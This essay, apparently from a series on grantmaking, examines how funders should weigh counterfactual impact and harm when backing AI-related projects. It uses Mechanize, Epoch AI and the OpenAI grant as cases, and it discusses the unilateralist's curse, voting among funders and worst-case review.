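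Mechanize had rivals. It sells AI labs simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks such as debugging an application and is trained using the grades it receives. Deeptune, a startup that sells much the same thing, raised $43 million (Lazarus, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*). Another startup, Mercor, bought Deeptune four months later (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). A third competitor, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists a round of only $9.1 million for Mechanize in April 2026.

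These deals make it likely that the labs could have bought similar products elsewhere by 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2025, because a rival's funding date does not show when it had a working product. If Mechanize was several months ahead, its replaceability may have been below 0.9.

People also disagree about whether Mechanize's effect is harmful. Its founders expect automation to bring "vast abundance" and much higher living standards. If they are right, Open Philanthropy should count its 4% as a benefit, though people who think faster automation is dangerous would count it as a harm.

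Epoch AI could have sped up AI progress even if nobody had left. It worked with OpenAI on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability, and it acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI. It says it aims to improve public understanding, and its clients have included the British government and the EU's AI Office as well as AI companies. A good measure of progress helps regulators anticipate what is coming, but developers can also use it to find what to improve.

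Coefficient Giving evidently still thinks the research is worth funding. It gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched, and $22.7 million in October 2026, the largest grant on the list.

### The same standard for good and harm

"Someone else would have done it" is a common defence against blame, but the same argument also takes away credit. If companies would have automated work just as soon without Mechanize, Mechanize is not responsible for the jobs people lose or the wealth automation creates. Barnett and colleagues hope to hasten automation. If they bring it forward by a month, they are responsible for that month's harms as well as its benefits.

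Critics of niche projects who believe that small teams cannot change the course of AI have little reason to worry about Mechanize, and even less reason to worry about the funder of its founders' previous employer. If a startup of that size can do serious harm by helping to automate jobs, a similar startup might do serious good by building augmentation tools. Likewise, defenders of the OpenAI grant who say that OpenAI would have grown anyway cannot also credit the grant with any cures that OpenAI's models may help to find.

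Harmful and beneficial projects can still differ in how many rivals are working on the same thing. Suppose a simulated workplace for training coding agents does $10 million of harm a year, but a rival would have released one a month later. The project is then responsible for about $0.8 million of harm. If a free fact-checker does $10 million of good a year and nobody else would have built one for three years, its developers deserve credit for $30 million of good.

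This difference often favours augmentation tools. If a fact-checker does harm by slightly speeding up AI in general, most of that harm would have happened anyway, because rich companies are already speeding it up. Its benefits go to readers whom those companies neglect. But this does not excuse every harm. If newspapers adopt a biased fact-checker that no company would have built, the harm from its bias is no more likely to have happened anyway than the tool's benefits.

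In the earlier table, a funder who assumes that r is 0.5 for good hits and 0.9 for harmful ones expects to gain $0.7 million per project. If r is actually 0.9 for both, the funder loses $0.1 million per project. Anyone who assumes a lower r for good hits should be able to name the rivals that would have done the harm and explain why they would not have done the good.

### When a useful tool speeds up AI

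Some people worry that any useful AI product could bring powerful AI closer and leave less time to prepare for it. Forethought thinks the risk depends on how closely a tool is connected to AI research. Negotiation software, for example, has little connection to that research. It might still speed up AI development by attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, so the tool's direct benefits should usually matter more.

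Tools that automate research are a harder case, because progress in automating one field may help to automate others. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the benefit of more time to prepare. Suppose a research assistant does $20 million of good but brings powerful AI forward by a day. If an extra year of preparation is worth $10 billion, a day is worth about $27 million, and the assistant does more harm than good. If it brings powerful AI forward by only an hour, the lost preparation is worth about $1.1 million, and the assistant is well worth building.

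Nobody can measure an effect of one hour or one day, so the comparison mainly helps a funder decide which projects need a closer look. A fact-checker for newspapers seems fairly safe. Elicit needs a closer look, since AI researchers can use it too. Forethought adds that the balance may change over time, because going without useful tools does more harm as AI applications affect more of what matters.

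### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all funders want to do good, they may back too many harmful projects when any one of them can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the optimiser's curse, except that many people are judging one project instead of one person judging many.

Suppose a project would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each funder estimates the value with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1, and pays for the project if the estimate is positive. A single funder has a 16% chance of funding it. With N funders, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is about 50% for four funders and 82% for ten.

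Hits-based funders are especially exposed to the risk of funding a harmful project because they look for projects that others have turned down. If nine funders have refused a proposal, it probably won't happen without the tenth, so the tenth funder is hard to replace and the grant looks valuable. But the nine may have refused because they thought the project would do harm, so their refusals can also be a warning against funding it.

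One remedy is for each funder to set a higher bar by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else thought it was a bad idea. In a version of the model where true values average zero and vary as much as the errors do, a funder should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two funders, and above 1 if there are four.

Funders could also vote. In this model, with five funders, the harmful project has a 58% chance of going ahead if any one of them can fund it alone, but a 3% chance if it needs a majority. A good project with a value of +1 would still win a majority 97% of the time.

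The model overstates the benefit of voting, though, because it assumes that funders make independent mistakes. Karnofsky expects the best ideas to sound wrong to most people, in which case funders will often make the same mistake. A vote among likely backers in 1953 would probably have stopped the contraceptive pill. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection, that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable. They also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have helped to correct this. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the historical record as a reason to reject their advice.

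A funder can keep some of the benefit of both views by asking why others refused to fund a project. If nine funders think it will fail, the tenth risks little more than its own money by disagreeing, but if they think it will succeed and do damage, other people bear much of the risk. Karnofsky's case for ignoring conventional opinion is strong when others doubt that a project will work, and much weaker when they fear what will happen if it does. The distinction is imperfect, since many people in the 1950s thought that an effective contraceptive would be harmful.

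Consulting others is easier than holding a vote. Before making the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy spoke to several other organisations, including AI labs and groups concerned with safety. Consultation can correct a funder's mistakes, but not if everyone it consults makes the same ones.

### The worst plausible case

Karnofsky asks how much damage a misguided project could do, and uses the answer to decide how cautious to be and how much time to spend on the arguments against it. This works best when the danger is easy to imagine. If a team wants to build software that forges court records to train a detector, a funder can see at once that the forgery software might leak, and could then insist on strict security or refuse the grant.

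Indirect harm is much easier to miss. In 2022, a funder of Epoch AI might have worried that Epoch's research would help AI companies, but would have been less likely to foresee that some of its staff would start one. Even a funder who foresaw this could not easily have stopped them from leaving.

When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, it already believed that advanced AI might cause a global catastrophe. The best case was also enormous, and comparing it with the worst requires some idea of how likely each is and how much the grant would change those chances. In its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy said that supporting OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership, but it gave no estimate of the harm that faster progress might do.

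The unilateralist's curse also affects who should check a project for harm, because the person most excited about it is the most likely to have underestimated its dangers. A funder could pay someone who turned the project down to write out the worst case, and require its own staff to answer it before they approve the grant.
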